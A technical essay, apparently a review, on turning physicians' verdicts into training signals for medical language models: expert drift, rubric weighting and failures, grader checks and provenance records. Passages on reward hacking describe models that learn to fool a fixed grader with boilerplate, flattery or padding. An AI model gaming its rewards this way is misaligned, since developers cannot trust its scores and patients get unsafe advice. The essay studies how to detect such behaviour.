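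The same logic applies to A. If her pass rate falls on new answers but not on anchor items, the answers have probably got worse. If it falls on both, her standard has changed, and she can't yet tell whether the answers have changed as well. Anchor items are harder to use with a physician than with a language model. She may remember a striking case for years, and every repeat takes time she could have spent on a new answer, whereas a model called afresh each time doesn't remember the items and can score thousands of them cheaply. A developer would therefore need to rotate the anchor items and accept slower alarms than Li reports.

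### What to do with the old labels

Once the developer knows that A has become stricter, they have to decide what to do with her 400 verdicts from January. If the anchor items are typical, she would now give a different verdict on about 88 of them. The developer can keep the old verdicts, ask her to judge the answers again, give the old verdicts less weight, or stop using them.

Keeping A's January verdicts makes sense if the cause was random inconsistency or a worse model, because her standard hasn't changed. It may also make sense if she has become stricter for no good reason, since her January standard could have been the better one. In that case, the April verdicts need correcting. The developer could ask other physicians to review the 22 answers on which she changed her mind, without telling them which verdict came first.

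If A judged all 400 answers again, the verdicts would match her current standard, but some would also change by chance. Of the 22 changes, 5 went against the trend, so perhaps another 5 in the main direction were also chance, which leaves about 12 that reflect the stricter standard. If a guideline caused the shift, the developer can save effort by asking her to rejudge only the answers it covers. They should stop using the old verdicts on any of those answers she has no time to rejudge, because a model trained on them would learn outdated medicine.

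Weighting comparisons by age requires no further work from A. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts direct preference optimization so that the reward for an answer can change over time and older comparisons count for less. A discount factor sets how fast their weight falls. A value of 1 gives the ordinary method, in which age doesn't matter. With a factor of 0.9 per month, a comparison from three months ago would count 73% as much as a new one. The method requires no information about when or how preferences changed, but it assumes that the total change has some limit.

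A verdict's age is a crude guide to whether it is out of date. Expert A kept 78 of her 100 verdicts, and discounting by age would weaken those just as much as the other 22. It would also respond slowly to a sudden change. If a new guideline made some verdicts wrong overnight, a monthly factor of 0.9 would still give them about 10% of their original weight after 22 months. Discounting suits a standard that moves gradually across many kinds of case, and the developer can only know whether this has happened by having the expert judge old cases again.

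Another approach is to forget only what has changed. *PEARL* (2026) describes a learning method for cases where some users' preferences change and others' don't. In one simulation, 75% of the users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. Every method did much worse during the change. Afterwards PEARL recovered steadily, and by the tenth round its average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a simpler method that always chose what currently looked best. However, these simulated users came to like exactly what they had disliked, which experts rarely do. A still agrees with most of her earlier verdicts.

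Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when developers rely on old expert judgements. After the first round of ratings, they tuned a language model to predict the researchers' scores and used it to choose the six AI-written ideas for the second round. Tuning improved the model's agreement with the first-round ratings. But once Zhang's team corrected the second-round scores for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the new selection was no better than the old one. They conclude that fitting a system to expert opinion at one point in time brings only temporary gains.

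That conclusion depends heavily on the correction. One version subtracts each person's change on a single idea, and those changes were noisy and not clearly different from zero on average. An average of 2.78 of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, which limited how much the second selection could improve. The experiment shows that a developer can mistake more generous raters for a better system, but not whether new ratings, discounting or anything else would have produced lasting gains.

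No study seems to compare all four options on experts' verdicts about a language model. Researchers could easily train one copy of the model on each version of A's data, but the copies would be hard to score, because a test based on A's January or April verdicts would favour the copy trained on those verdicts. Researchers would again need cases with known outcomes, which would also show whether A's stricter standard catches more heart attacks or only sends more people to hospital.

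## Turning judgements into a training signal

Even with every disagreement settled, 400 verdicts are far too few for reinforcement learning. If a training run has 200 steps and the model answers 64 questions eight times each at every step, it produces 102,400 answers. A physician who spent a minute on each answer would need about 1,700 hours, so a reward model or an automated grader has to judge them instead. It can reward what the physicians meant only if their meaning is preserved when their verdicts are converted into a form it can apply.

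### One remark, four conversions

Suppose a 29-year-old woman writes that her left calf has been swollen for two days and that she now gets out of breath on the stairs. The model recommends compression stockings and an appointment next week. Physician A fails the answer and writes, "This should have sent her to hospital." A swollen calf with breathlessness can mean that a blood clot has travelled to the lungs, which can be fatal.

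A comparison requires a second answer to the same message, such as one that sends her to an emergency department. The developer then records that A prefers it. A reward model can learn directly from this preference, but the record leaves out A's reason. If the preferred answer is also longer or more confident, one pair isn't enough to tell which difference A cared about. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses. It cites evidence that combining ratings, comparisons and descriptions can produce better reward models than using only one.

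A rubric criterion keeps the reason: "Tells the user to go to an emergency department today, because a swollen calf and breathlessness can mean a clot in the lungs." A grader can apply this to any answer to the woman's message. But whoever wrote the criterion added details that A never gave, such as "today", and an answer that sends her to hospital without mentioning a clot might now fail. The criterion also needs a weight, which A didn't provide.

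A general rule, such as "Tell users to seek emergency care when their symptoms could be life-threatening", also covers cases A never saw, such as chest pain or a sudden weak arm. But it loses A's threshold. Almost any headache could be life-threatening, so a grader that takes "could" literally will reward sending everyone to hospital, which is what B fears for frail patients. A more sensible grader will apply its own threshold for acceptable risk, which no physician has approved.

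An expert's written criticism can also guide a rewrite. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a text and a person's written criticism of it, and had the model write five new versions. A model then chose the version that best followed the criticism, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the chosen versions. On summaries of Reddit posts, this worked at least as well as fine-tuning on summaries that people had written. Adding a reward model trained on comparisons, to pick the best of 64 outputs, worked better than using written criticism or comparisons alone.

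The step that chose between the five versions was weak. Its choice beat a random version 56% of the time, while the longest version did so 65%. Today's models follow criticism much better than the GPT-3 models in this study, but a rewrite would still contain medical statements that A never made, such as how long the woman can safely wait. A should read the rewrite before the model is trained on it.

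### Rubric-based reinforcement learning

When the developer trains with a rubric, each step of the run goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a question that has a rubric.
2. The automated grader reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.
3. A weighted sum turns those decisions into a reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. It adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
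5. The changed model answers the next questions.

Gunjal and colleagues calculated the reward by dividing the weight of the criteria that the answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general formula that lets the grader score each criterion instead of only marking it as met or not met.

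In this invented rubric for the woman with the swollen calf, the most important criterion has the highest weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Thorough answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department today | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that her symptoms can mean a clot | 8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that would need an ambulance | 7 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about surgery, long journeys and contraception | 5 | Met | Not met |
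| Tells her not to massage the leg | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain, kind language | 5 | Met | Met |
| Reward | 40 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 23/40 = 0.575 |

The thorough answer leaves her at home, which could kill her, but it scores higher than the short answer that sends her to hospital. Suppose the model also wrote two worse answers, which scored 0.425 and 0.25. The average is then 0.50, so the thorough answer is 0.25 above average and the short one only 0.075. Training therefore pushes the model more than three times as hard towards the thorough answer as towards the short one.

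The developer could raise the weight of the hospital criterion above 17, so that the short answer scores higher than the thorough one, or give no reward to an answer that fails this criterion. The second option, a gate, protects the essential point, but a single grading mistake can remove a good answer's entire reward.

### How rubrics fail

Wrong weights are one of nine faults in the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), which Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, based on research into educational testing. The examples here are invented:

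| Failure | Example in an urgent-care rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Responds with appropriate urgency" |
| Ungrounded verification | "Follows current guidelines", with no guideline named |
| Non-atomicity | One criterion for naming the cause, giving a time limit and asking about medicines |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about going to hospital |
| Misalignment | Points for a precise diagnosis when the user asked what to do |
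| Rigidity | Only the words "emergency department" count, so "call an ambulance" fails |
| Redundancy | Two criteria that both reward mentioning a clot |
| Hackability | "Mentions at least five warning signs", relevant or not |
| Miscalibrated weighting | More points for kindness than for sending her to hospital |

Aich and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snorkel AI, took 60 rubrics written by human experts and damaged them in known ways. They calculated 17 measures of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were and how much they overlapped. A simple classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the type of damage and was right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubrics and was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. The classifier had an advantage because it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged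 original, which a developer with a faulty rubric would not have.

Aich and colleagues checked the weights using the content validity ratio. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), which runs from −1 to 1. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. But GPT-5.5 simulated all five experts on the panel, so this shows only that a language model and the human experts ranked the criteria differently, and the human experts may have been right. A developer could easily ask A, B and C which criteria they consider essential.

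The researchers also calculated how much of its score a response could keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. When core criteria had different weights, they used the one with the lowest weight. The average was 95%. If only the hospital criterion is core, the figure for the invented rubric is 75%, and that was already enough to teach the model the wrong answer. Long rubrics score high on this measure because each criterion has a small share of the weight, but an answer that misses something essential still loses very little of its score.

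*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied an earlier version of RIFT, which covered eight faults, to rubrics written by physicians for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' conversations with models. GPT-5.4 classed 65.4% of the 1,135 criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic. These figures depend heavily on which model does the judging. Across five models, the share of criteria classed as non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the models barely agreed on which criteria had each fault, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30. Without physicians' verdicts on the same criteria, we can't tell which model was most accurate.

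Dixit and Hosseini's experiment on non-atomic criteria, which list several things, is more convincing because they regraded the same answers. They split each criterion into separate ones that shared its marks. Splitting lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points where the original criterion gave full marks for "at least one of the following", and raised them by 18.9 points where it required "all of the following". The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

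A stable ranking of models is only partly reassuring if the rubric is used for training, because training depends on how one model's answers to the same question compare with each other. Under an "all of the following" criterion, an answer that meets two of three requirements scores zero, the same as one that meets none, so the model can't learn that the first answer is better. Splitting such a criterion into separate ones isn't always right, as Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge. If calling an ambulance and going to an emergency department would each be safe, an answer shouldn't lose points for recommending only one.

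### Repairing a rubric against real answers

Some faults in a rubric appear only when somebody uses it on real answers. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has several models attempt the same task. A grader then checks every attempt against every criterion and gives evidence for each verdict. If good attempts fail a criterion, the criterion is probably unfair. If two attempts differ in an important way but no criterion covers the difference, the rubric is incomplete. A criterion that every attempt meets doesn't help tell them apart, though it may still be a necessary safety rule. If the verdict changes when the grader repeats its work or reads a paraphrase, the criterion is too vague to check. A model edits the faulty criteria and the grader tries again.

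For example, two answers might both tell the woman to go to hospital, but one tells her to drive herself even though she is short of breath. If both earn the same reward, the rubric needs a criterion about how she should get there.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Their rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task alone. Repair may explain little of this difference, because the rubric writer in RubricCraft also saw how a correct solution differed from the original spreadsheet, and repairs based on a single attempt left the grading unchanged. Attempts by three families of models exposed other faults. AI reviewers judged 19 of the resulting repairs and found 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful.

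One cause of harm was accepting a mistake that all three models had made. In medicine, if every attempt told the woman to wait until next week, the method might treat the hospital criterion as unfair and relax it. Each repair should therefore require a physician's approval.

### Checking the grader

A grader can misapply even a good rubric, so the developer should hold back some expert verdicts, say 100 of the 400, and compare the grader's verdicts with them. Suppose the physicians failed 20 of these answers, and the grader passes 12 of those 20 and wrongly fails 2 of the other 80. It agrees with the physicians on 86% of the answers but misses 60% of the dangerous ones, and training will teach the model to produce more answers like those the grader passes. The developer should therefore measure agreement separately on the answers that physicians passed and on those they failed.

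Another check is to reverse the criterion. If an answer meets "tells her to go to hospital", it should fail "does not tell her to go to hospital". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with criteria from 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict flipped as it should in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma (7 billion parameters) wrote the answers, and in 32.2% when Llama 3.1 (8 billion) did.

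The only grader in this test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It marked both the criterion and its reversal "not met" in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. It may have tended to answer "not met" whatever the criterion. But another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversals, and although the researchers inspected them by hand, some may not have been true opposites. For instance, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "gives the right dose of aspirin" and "gives the wrong dose of aspirin". The flip rates could therefore overstate the grader's errors.

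They also kept the criterion fixed and gave the grader two answers, one written to meet it and one to violate it. The grader judged both correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25%, so this grader was only a little better than chance.

Bagaria and colleagues write that limited model capacity does not cause the problem, but they did not repeat either test with a stronger grader. Other evidence suggests that a stronger grader would do better. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, the models, including GPT-5.4, agreed with each other on whether answers met the criteria at kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, more than they could have by guessing. They could still share a bias, and their agreement doesn't show that physicians would agree with them. A developer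 can run the reversal test on their own grader in an afternoon, with a physician to confirm that each reversed criterion is a true opposite.

The developer can also test the same grader by paraphrasing. The verdict should stay the same if "tells her to go to an emergency department" becomes "advises her to visit A&E". If the verdict changes, either the criterion is unclear or the grader is reacting to particular words.

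### Finding out what preference data would teach

Reward models have no written criteria, so they can learn to reward the wrong feature without anyone noticing. If the answers that sent patients to hospital also happened to be longer, the model could learn to reward length. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the opposite pattern in data that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. The rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones, so a model trained on those labels could learn to be brief.

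Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, offer a way to find such patterns before training. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference with about four features out of a possible 32.
2. Show a language model the pairs in which a feature is strongest and ask it to name the feature in plain words, such as "uses emojis".
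3. Estimate how much each feature affects people's choices between answers of the same length.

The first two steps need no human verdicts, so a developer can do them before paying any physicians. If both answers in every pair recommend going to hospital, the model can't learn when to recommend it from the physicians' choices, so the developer needs more varied answers.

Using the method, Movva and colleagues found that two popular datasets conflict on whether a model should refuse requests. On LMArena, a website where the public votes on models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets could therefore give the model contradictory training on refusals. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena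 data, a reward model's safety score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

The features captured only 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, which leaves much of what a reward model learns undescribed. A bigger limitation for physicians' feedback is that Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers that represent a text are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. The method could reveal that A, B and C prefer formal or confident answers, but probably not that they prefer answers with the wrong dose.

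*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which physicians could read and dispute. *SAFER* (2025) finds the features in a trained reward model that differ most between chosen and rejected answers, then uses GPT-4o to identify which of them concern safety. If either method showed that formal language mattered more than urgency, the developer could correct the data before using the reward model to train anything else.

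### When a fixed criterion changes its meaning

A grader that passes every check at the start can still fail at step 200, because by then the model writes different answers. Shan and Shao use the term semantic drift for a change in what a criterion means while its wording stays the same. This differs from the criteria drift described earlier, in which people revise their own criteria as they read. They identify three causes of semantic drift. First, as answers improve, applying a criterion such as "gives accurate advice" shifts from catching gross errors to judging fine details. Second, the model may learn to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, for example by ending every answer with "seek emergency care if you feel worse". Third, the grader may change if the developer retrains it along the way.

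Shan and Shao propose to measure drift on a fixed set of reference answers:

drift = 1 − correlation between the grader's current scores and its original scores

They say nobody has validated this measure yet, and they report no measurements of their own. They cite a system called EvoLM as direct evidence of drift. In EvoLM, a vague criterion about mathematical accuracy became a demand for the answer 144, but this was a change in the criterion's wording. Li's anchor items for automated judges, described earlier, provide closer evidence because they detected a real change of judge, though not during training.

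The proposed measure also has a serious gap, because it can detect a change in the grader but not the other two causes. If the grader never changes and always gives the same text the same score, its scores on fixed answers will stay the same for the whole run. Measured drift will then be zero even if the model has learned to fool the grader completely.

The drift score also doesn't show whether the grader has become stricter or more lenient. Suppose the grader originally passed 60 of 100 reference answers. If it later fails 10 of those and changes nothing else, the correlation is 0.82 and drift is 0.18. If instead 5 passes become fails and 5 fails become passes, the correlation is 0.79 and drift is 0.21. Drift is lower in the first case, even though the grader has clearly become stricter. Counting the changes in each direction, as with A's anchor items, would show the difference.

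To catch a model that exploits a fixed grader, the developer has to check new answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the researchers grade the model's latest answers every 20 training steps, once with the training grader and once with a stronger model from another family. They track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met. If the training grader is merely lenient, the gap stays about the same. If the training grader's score rose from 0.60 at step 20 to 0.90 at step 200, while the stronger model's score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, the model would mostly have learned to exploit the training grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives the grader known biases to study how they lead the model to exploit it. Typical exploits include flattery, self-praise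 and padding.

A better grader solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger graders greatly reduced false credit but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, strong graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The invented rubric for the woman has the same weakness, because it doesn't penalise putting the advice to go to hospital after six paragraphs about stockings.

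### How much expert checking the grader needs

The reference judges in *Rubric Dropout* and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* were language models, which may make the same mistakes as the training grader. Physicians therefore need to check some of the new answers, especially those the grader has passed. If they read 59 randomly chosen passed answers and find none dangerous, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of passed answers are dangerous. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to read 299 and again find none dangerous.

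In a run of 200 steps with a check every 20, reading 59 answers per check comes to 590 answers, more than the 400 the physicians originally judged. If all three physicians read every answer, they must give 1,770 verdicts. To reduce their workload, a stronger model could do the regular checks, with physicians called in at the start, at the end, and whenever the gap between the two graders widens. The physicians could also read the answers on which the graders disagree, since faults are most likely there, but only the random sample can support a claim about all the answers.

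Even a clean random sample can miss a problem that affects few people. If 3% of the questions come from frail patients, a sample of 59 will contain about two of them, so the developer needs a separate sample for any group the physicians are worried about. Whenever a check leads the developer to change the rubric or replace the grader, the count of clean answers restarts at zero, because the earlier checks tested a different reward.

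## Keeping a record that an outsider can check

Before using physicians' verdicts to update a model, a developer may combine them, rewrite the criteria, replace the grader or ask the physicians to judge some answers again. If the model later starts telling everyone with a swollen calf to go to hospital, an outside auditor must rely on the developer's record of each step to find out why.

A provenance record is a log linking a training example to the person, instructions, rubric version and processing steps that produced it. An auditor can use it to check that the experts' verdicts exist and that the log has no gaps. The auditor needs further evidence to check that the developer trained on those verdicts, because a developer could keep perfect records of one dataset and train on another. Even proof of training would not establish that the verdicts had the claimed effect, which depends on what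 the model would have done without them.

### A complete record for one verdict

This invented record covers physician A's verdict on the answer to the 29-year-old woman with a swollen calf and breathlessness. Each hash is a short fingerprint of a file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 212 of 400, first version |
| Expert | P-017 |
| Qualifications | Emergency physician, more than 10 years in practice; developer checked the licence on 8 January 2026 |
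| Output shown | Full text of the woman's message and the answer, from model checkpoint M-40; no other answer on screen |
| Instructions | Version 1.2, hash 5b0e…c713 |
| Criterion | Version 3: "Tells the user to seek urgent care when the symptoms call for it" |
| Raw verdict | Not met |
| Reason | "This should have sent her to hospital." |
| Time | 21 January 2026, opened 14:02:10, submitted 14:03:25 |
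| AI assistance | None, according to the expert |
| Combination rule | Majority of three, version 1. B: not met. C: met. Training label: not met |
| Exclusions | Kept; no exclusions in this dataset |
| Dataset | Version 1.0, 400 labels, hash e41a…09d2 |
| Training configuration | Started from M-40; code version, settings and random seed in file T-7, hash 93cc…5e18 |
| Resulting checkpoint | M-41, hash 0d7f…b6a4 |
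| Approval | Head of clinical safety, 16 February 2026, after reading test report R-12 |

The developer should add to this record but never overwrite it. If A judges the answer again in April under a new guideline, the new verdict gets its own entry, which links to the old one. Version 1.1 of the dataset then lists every label that changed. The developer should also keep every version of the rubric. If someone changes "urgent care" to "an emergency department", A's January verdict must stay attached to the old wording. Otherwise an auditor could mistake a change in the rubric for a change in A's standard.

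The raw verdicts need their own field because the training label can hide a lot of disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, collects three to five ratings per item, keeps the three that agree most, averages them and rounds the result. Suppose five people give scores of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale. The rule keeps 1, 1 and 2, which gives a label of 1, while the average of all five scores would round to 3. The rule is public, unlike most developers' rules, but an auditor who saw only the three remaining scores would think the raters nearly agreed.

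Exclusions can change a dataset just as much. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle sensitive information, the researchers reviewed suspicious annotators by hand and removed all the work of those they confirmed as poor. This policy is sensible, but a developer could also use it to remove B, whose verdicts on frail patients are inconvenient. The record should therefore keep the excluded verdicts, with the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who decided.

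Written reasons are useful even if nobody trains on them. The 16 annotators for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had to justify each choice between two reports, and the researchers used the justifications only for auditing and quality control. An auditor can see from A's one-line reason that she objected to the missing referral, not the compression stockings.

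The entry on AI assistance is the weakest in the table, because the developer has only A's word for it. If A and B both paste the answers into the same chatbot, they will probably agree more often, and the model will learn the chatbot's opinions, recorded as the physicians' own. Recorded times can expose the most obvious cases, such as a verdict five seconds after a long answer appeared, but not a physician who spends a minute reading the chatbot's view.

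Offering experts help openly may work better than banning it. The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* had to give their own judgement before they saw an analysis of the case, and could then revise it. If the record keeps both the first and the final judgement, an auditor can count how often experts changed their minds after seeing the analysis.

### Hashes and signed logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of A's reason produces a completely different hash, and with a good function there is no practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the developer gives an outsider the dataset's hash in January, the outsider can check in June whether the file has changed.

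*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) arranges the hashes in a tree. The developer hashes each piece of data and each training batch, then hashes the results together until a single root hash remains, and signs it. To prove that A's verdict belongs to a tree of 400 records, the developer needs to reveal only her record and up to nine other hashes, so the auditor doesn't have to see anyone else's verdicts.

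In a signed log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so deleting an expert's verdict breaks every later link. But the developer holds the signing key and could rebuild the chain without that verdict. The log is convincing only if someone outside the company already has a copy of a recent hash.

Hashes also protect a record only against changes made after they are computed. If an employee changes A's "not met" to "met" before the first hash is computed, every later check will succeed. A could guard against this by signing each verdict herself and keeping a copy of the signature.

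### Did the developer train on these data?

The most direct check is to retrain the model from the same starting point and compare the weights. This requires the same data in the same order, and the same settings, software and random seed. Even then, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding, and these small differences can grow over a long run.

An earlier method, proof-of-learning, allows for small differences when training is repeated. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints and rejects the proof if the resulting weights are too far from the saved ones. Checking every checkpoint would mean repeating the whole training run, and the verifier has to see the unencrypted weights, which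 most companies guard closely.

Repeating a training run is more practical for expert feedback than for the long first round of training. With eight examples per step, one pass of supervised fine-tuning over 400 examples takes 50 steps. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. Repeating the run described earlier, with 200 steps and 102,400 answers, would require a log of every answer and reward and a copy of the grader. If the grader is another company's model and that company has withdrawn it, nobody can reproduce the scores.

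Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They propose two checks that need less computation. The developer can commit to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to manipulate the run. The verifier can also look for signs of memorisation, because a model temporarily fits examples it has just seen better than it fits others. If checkpoints taken just after the model supposedly trained on A's verdicts show no such effect, the developer's account is doubtful.

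The memorisation check can support the claim that the developer used A's verdicts, but it says little about what else the developer used. According to Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, such statistical checks cannot reliably detect additional, undeclared data. Their own method tries to do so by recording the entire run:

1. At every update, the system hashes the data batch and takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after, by multiplying them by a fixed matrix that gives a much smaller set of numbers.
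2. It signs these entries and adds them to a log in which each one depends on the last.
3. It replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data and training code really turn the old weights into the new ones.

A dishonest developer would have to change the weights without altering the fingerprints. Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights, and in their tests a deliberate attack on the fingerprints did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour without being detected. When 1% of updates were replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

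With these replays, the method detected almost every attack that used as much data as earlier research found necessary to poison a model. A few altered medical verdicts could be much harder to catch. If a developer falsifies only one update, replaying 1% of updates gives a 1% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one rises to about 18% with 20 false updates and 95% with around 300. A run with only 200 updates should therefore have a much higher replay rate, and replaying all of them may be practical.

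The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. A stricter version would replace this assumption with cryptographic proof, but it would be slower. Their experiments covered training models of up to 2 billion parameters from scratch, so they don't show how well the method would work for reinforcement learning with an outside grader.

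Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the conflict with trade secrecy, because they let a developer prove that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data or weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning and ties the proof to the origin of the data and to a policy on its use. The main obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times larger, so even if the time grew only in proportion to size, each update could take more than ten minutes to prove.

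These methods can prove that training used a file in which expert P-017 marked answer 212 as "not met", but they can't prove that P-017 is a physician, that she read the answer, or that her judgment was medically correct.

### What developers and researchers publish

An outsider could not rebuild even the first half of A's record from most published accounts of human feedback. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers usually reported how researchers recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks), the annotators' expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). They provided the annotation guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks and mentioned annotator training for only 18.7%.

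Agreement statistics are often missing too. The papers from 2022 to 2025 named no agreement measure for 1,103 of 1,901 tasks (58%) and described no way of settling disagreements for 76%. Some of these tasks had a single annotator, so there was no agreement to report or disagreement to settle, and the share of real omissions is smaller than either figure. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets, even though their main conclusions often depend on those people's judgements.

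These percentages are approximate because a language model extracted them from the papers, and its agreement with carefully checked labels was only moderate (an alpha of 0.61, about the same as between two people). They may also make reporting look better than it is, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract. Reporting has improved since 2018, but there was no clear jump after the main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

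Open preference datasets let outsiders inspect more, but they often omit the reasons behind a choice. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five of them in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and found that detailed notes on individual examples were mostly missing. In four of the five, an independent reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model may be wrong about many of the other pairs, and without the annotators' reasons it is hard to tell which labels are bad.

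Companies that build the largest models have become less open about human feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Most of the useful detail came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Of these documents, only an early OpenAI paper included its full guidelines for annotators, and only an early Anthropic paper came with its preference data. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the companies used human feedback, if they used any. Chalkidis suggests that the reasons include secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities, and the growing use of feedback from models instead of people.

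*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve of these concern how a company acquires its data, including the instructions it gives to data workers. Companies averaged 31% on those twelve, with OpenAI at 8%, Anthropic at 25% and Google at 33%. IBM scored 100%, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose this much. But even a perfect score wouldn't let an auditor trace a single verdict, because the index covers descriptions of the data, not individual records.

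### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate. The listed uses include emergency patient triage, so a tool sold to decide who needs urgent care could be high-risk, while a general chatbot that someone asks about jaw pain probably would not be.

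Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training and test data properly. This covers where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what the developer assumes they measure. That last item comes close to a question of validity, such as whether the physicians' verdicts measure how safe the advice is or only how stern it sounds. The article doesn't require a minimum number of experts, a particular level of agreement, or a record of each verdict.

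The technical documentation must describe where the data came from, how the developer selected them, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning them. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A general description of the labelling procedure might satisfy these rules without recording what A, B and C each decided.

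Article 12 of the Act separately requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it operates, so that people can spot risks and monitor its use. This duty doesn't cover the physicians' work before training, so a developer could log every conversation with the finished system and still have no record of A's verdict.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document the training process, what the model optimises for, and the type, origin and curation of the data, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose systemic risks. Here too, the law does not expressly require developers to record who judged the outputs, how often the experts agreed or how the developer settled their disagreements.

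Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. The plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making them and assesses their risks and benefits. The protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and release the update.

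This suits auditing expert feedback better than the European rules do in one respect. The manufacturer has to commit to its methods and pass marks before it sees the results, so an auditor can compare the plan with what happened. But the guidance contains recommendations, applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and does not prescribe a rule for combining experts' verdicts or a log of each verdict.

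### Privacy, secrecy and candour

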